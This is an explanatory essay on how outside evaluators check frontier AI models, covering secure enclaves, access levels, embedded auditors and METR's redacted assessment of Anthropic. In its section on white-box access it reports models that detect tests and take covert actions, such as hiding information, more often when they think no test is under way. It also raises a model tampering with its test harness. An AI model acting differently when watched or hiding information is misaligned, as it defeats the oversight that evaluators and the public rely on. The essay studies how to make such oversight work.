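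Mistakes in releasing a model are much harder to correct. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can fix the flaw for every user at once. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep using it.

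Published test items, like released model weights, can't be recalled, but the evaluator can replace the test. This requires new questions, and the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, it used an expanded set of questions and warned that the scores were not comparable with those in its first DeepSeek report. To compare Kimi with the older models, it also reported scores for DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 on the expanded set.

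Anyone who saved a model's weights can test it on the next set of questions. The developer of a closed model may have withdrawn it by the time a new test is ready. The evaluator then has to compare it with newer models indirectly, through other models that were run on both the old and new tests.

A developer that is unsure how much to open can release the evaluation procedure first and decide about the weights later. A spoiled test can be replaced, at some expense and with some loss of comparability, but a dangerous model stays in circulation once its weights are released. Hazardous test items are an exception, because they also stay in circulation after the test is replaced.

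## Checking results while model and test stay secret

Many evaluators keep their questions private and most frontier developers keep their weights private, so an outside check has to work while both stay secret. By late 2026, developers had tried running a secret test on a secret model inside a sealed computer. They had also let a few outsiders into their companies to examine evidence the public can't see.

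### Each side needs what the other hides

If an outside institute tests a closed model through an API, its questions arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. If the developer hands over a copy of the model instead, it risks losing something that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this "mutual privacy problem" with sets. P_M is what the model owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the equivalents for the other side. The problem exists when

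P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

so each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

An institute testing a model on its own 200 chemistry problems may want to see the model's internals, which the developer keeps secret. The developer may want to check that the institute isn't using its special access to extract weapons instructions or copy the model. The easiest way is to read everything the institute sends, including the 200 problems.

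The definition fits an ordinary benchmark run less well, since the developer doesn't need the problems and receives them only because it runs the model.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the car's emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is under way. It also controls the model throughout, so it could give the evaluator a different version from the one its customers get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID, which would identify the model without revealing how the developer built it.

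Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to keeping tests secret. One is that secrecy protects bad evaluators from scrutiny. They find this compelling, and propose that an independent body accredit evaluators and that secrecy vary with how sensitive the test is. The other is that a developer who knows the test plan can help. After an early audit by the non-profit evaluator METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than reveal the test plan to the developer, even if evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

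### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't define "appropriate" beyond saying that the access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of these standards.

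| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | The system prompt, the safeguards, hazardous topics in the training data | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, see token probabilities and see how the safety filters respond | Also how the developer ran its own evaluations | State of the art |
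| AL3 | Also read and change its internal values | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for the work, and AL3 allows more. The 20-day figure comes from the Code, which describes it as long enough for most evaluations.

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that meeting a standard such as "best practice" may not be enough to comply. Some developers had been providing less than the lowest level, AL1, requires. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had only about a week, which is too short. The researchers still think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies.

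The levels describe what the developer reveals, not whether it can see the evaluator's test. An evaluator with AL3 access on the developer's servers could still expose every question to the developer.

### Why evaluators want more, and why developers hesitate

A newer reason for evaluators to look inside a model is that models increasingly detect tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted covert actions, such as hiding relevant information. Removing passages that raised the possibility of a test increased the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages reduced it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers could not have run this experiment through an ordinary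 API, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

A model's awareness of being tested may also not appear in its written output. Anthropic examined the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the model's raw reasoning and internal values, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses the model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Testing models is Apollo's business, so it would benefit from this access, but much of its evidence comes from the developers' own experiments. These figures do not fully support its advice that evaluators should assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects the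 results, but they do show that a model's good behaviour in a test can be partly a response to the test.

Developers worry about what else an evaluator could do with deeper access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
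- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Many of the remedies, such as accounts that expire, logs of who did what, and work on the developer's premises, are routine in other industries. These protect the developer, but most do nothing to hide the test, and logs may make the test easier to see.

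### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. It can keep the model and the test secret at the same time. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and read its memory would find only encrypted data.

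The chip also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip puts the hashes in a signed report called an attestation. Before sending any data, a user compares these hashes with those of the software that both sides agreed on. The user also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

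A fingerprint means little to someone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone can build the software from it and get the same fingerprint. Users then know what the enclave will do with their data.

Evaluations make this harder because some of the code is secret too. The developer may want to hide how it runs the model, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers could be on the list, because it can't send anything out of the enclave. Software can confirm that the hidden code calls only approved functions without showing that code to the other side.

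### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried a double-blind evaluation on one of its own models. In this kind of evaluation, the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, and the code to run it. For one test, AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. For another test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software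 that coordinated the two sides. The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
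3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real files over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave won't run anything that only one side has approved.
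7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed should receive it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to the MLCommons prompts. AVERI therefore learned how the model behaved, but Google did not learn which questions had exposed a weakness unless AVERI told it.

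Before the pilot, Anthropic and the UK's institute had tried the method in 2024 on GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, with five rows of a public biology dataset. MLCommons had also used Google's enclaves to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models. The pilot was new in that it tested a closed language model on a closed benchmark belonging to a different organisation.

The technical report gives no scores for either test, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. It also omits the financial cost. Trask and colleagues say that running inside an enclave causes a slowdown of under 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and they did not measure it in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles than computing.

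Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one H100, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs dozens, and an enclave would also have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as the next step.

### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of the full design in three places.

| Design | Pilot |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's code, or confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions | Some of Google's code went into the enclave without either check |
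| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint | Google publishes the operating system's source code and fingerprints, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because they require private signing keys |
| Each participant verifies the attestation independently | Google's services signed and verified it |

AVERI could not check Google's code, because rewriting it to make that possible would have taken too much engineering for a pilot. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

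In the pilot, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, which also owned the cloud. An enclave protects its user as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. An unrelated cloud provider would have little reason to want the prompts.

How much this matters depends on whether the concern is accidental leaks or deliberate cheating. Accidents are probably more common. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and much of that leakage could have been accidental. An enclave should largely prevent careless leaks, in which prompts end up in a log that someone later uses for training, even if Google owns the machine. It gives weaker protection against a company that is determined to cheat and wrote some of the code inside. Google is unlikely to have cheated here, because it would have risked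 a scandal for a few safety prompts. A company would be more tempted to cheat on a test that decided whether it could release its best model.

Running the enclave on another company's cloud would remove part of the problem, and the procedure allows this because either side can start the enclave. But Google would then have to trust a competitor's machine with its weights. Having an independent service verify the attestation would also help, and would not require Google to move anything.

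### What an attestation can't show

If the institute runs its 200 chemistry problems this way and the score is 62%, the attestation shows that particular software ran on a genuine chip, but not that the grader accepts "500 mM" when the reference answer is "0.5 M". If the institute has hidden its grading code, the developer knows only that the hidden part can't send data out. An unfair grader can still pass that check, because comparing two pieces of text doesn't require sending data out.

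An attestation also covers only one run. If the two sides ran the test ten times and published only the best score, that score would still have a valid attestation. To rule this out, they would have to announce the number of runs in advance or publish all the results.

It also does not show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Trask and colleagues describe no check for this. Bucknall and colleagues expect that cryptography could eventually confirm that the two versions match, but the developer would also have to attest to the model in its commercial service.

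The institute could make a secret test more accountable later by publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of its problem file before the run. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the problems if the file also contained some random text. When the institute retired the test and released the file, anyone could compute the hash and confirm that these were the problems it had used. Chemists could then check the problems for mistakes, though this might be years after the run.

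Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with very capable models, because if a model tampered with its harness, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But they explain that the chip takes fingerprints as the software loads, and that someone who can log in could change the code afterwards. Detecting tampering by the model would therefore require a further check while the test is running.

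In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), the founder of the US government's testing centre argues for the opposite approach, in which developers test powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Public benchmarks would let people find bad questions, and they suit subjects where the questions do no harm. For weapons knowledge, an enclave contains the hazard but leaves the quality of the test to the evaluator.

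### Evaluators inside the companies

Some safety claims don't depend on a quick automated test. For example, if a company says that AI isn't yet speeding up its own research very much, checking the claim takes internal data, interviews and judgement.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

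Bank examiners work for a regulator that can compel a bank to let them in, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote the terms with them. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, although METR's published work on Anthropic suggests that METR was willing to be critical.

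### METR's conclusion and the missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

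Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If the redacted material explains how Anthropic made its research faster, this is a fair commercial reason and possibly a safety reason too.

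Readers still have a good deal of information. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR also lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing.

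A cautious reader of the published figures alone would conclude that Anthropic had probably sped up, but by an uncertain amount. To accept METR's figure of "about twice", the reader has to rely partly on METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The same is probably true of METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

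Redaction doesn't always do as much damage as it did in the Anthropic assessment, where readers lost much of the argument. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, it removed some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

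Later reports of the finding also tend to leave out its uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR's access was most valuable where it could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. From figures in the private report, METR calculated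 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. No outsider could have made METR's comparison from the public report.

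### Auditors without a standard

The US government has also encouraged outside checks through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

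Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed existing rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI auditors have anything similar. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks the evidence should be public, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

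The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point about companies' promises to give evaluators access. In the METR assessment, for example, eleven weeks of access gave METR a great deal of evidence, but the public received only part of it. An auditor that reported only "the company complies" would give readers even less, whatever it had seen.

A drawback of Cotra's proposal is that the most informative evidence may also help competitors or attackers. Companies could still publish a claim precise enough for an auditor to test, stating the measured speed-up, how they measured it and what number would change their plans. Auditors could then report whether the claim was true without revealing much more than the company had already published. If the audit criteria were secret, outsiders could not tell how strict the standard for passing was, which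 is also a problem with the unpublished US testing framework.

### Who can settle which dispute

The people inside these arrangements learn much more than those outside.

| Dispute | Evaluator | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer see the questions during the run? | Can check the attestation before sending them | Can check it if the parties share it | Has to trust the evaluator unless the parties publish it |
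| Did the score come from the model that customers use? | Only with the developer's help | Could demand that help, if the law allows | Has to trust the developer |
| Are the questions and answers sound? | Can check, within the limits of its own experts | Can check if it may read them | Can't check without at least a sample |
| Is the company's account of its own risks right? | Can compare it with internal evidence if it has access | Could ask for the unredacted findings | Gets the conclusion and some of the evidence |

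In the FrontierMath dispute, an enclave would have let Epoch run OpenAI's early version of o3 in its own harness without OpenAI releasing the model, while keeping a new set of problems hidden from OpenAI. It would not have helped with the problems OpenAI already owned, or with the wrong answers in the test, which Epoch found only later.

Regulators are better placed than the public to check results because they may be able to demand access. Bucknall and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. These experts could read both the test and the unredacted evidence, and would not depend on the developer to invite them back. The public would still have to trust the experts, but not a company's choice of evaluator.

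Commercial secrets lose much of their value as the technology advances, so Anthropic could release the redacted evidence in a year or two. Other researchers could then see whether they would have reached METR's conclusion, and readers would have a better idea of how far to rely on METR's next one.
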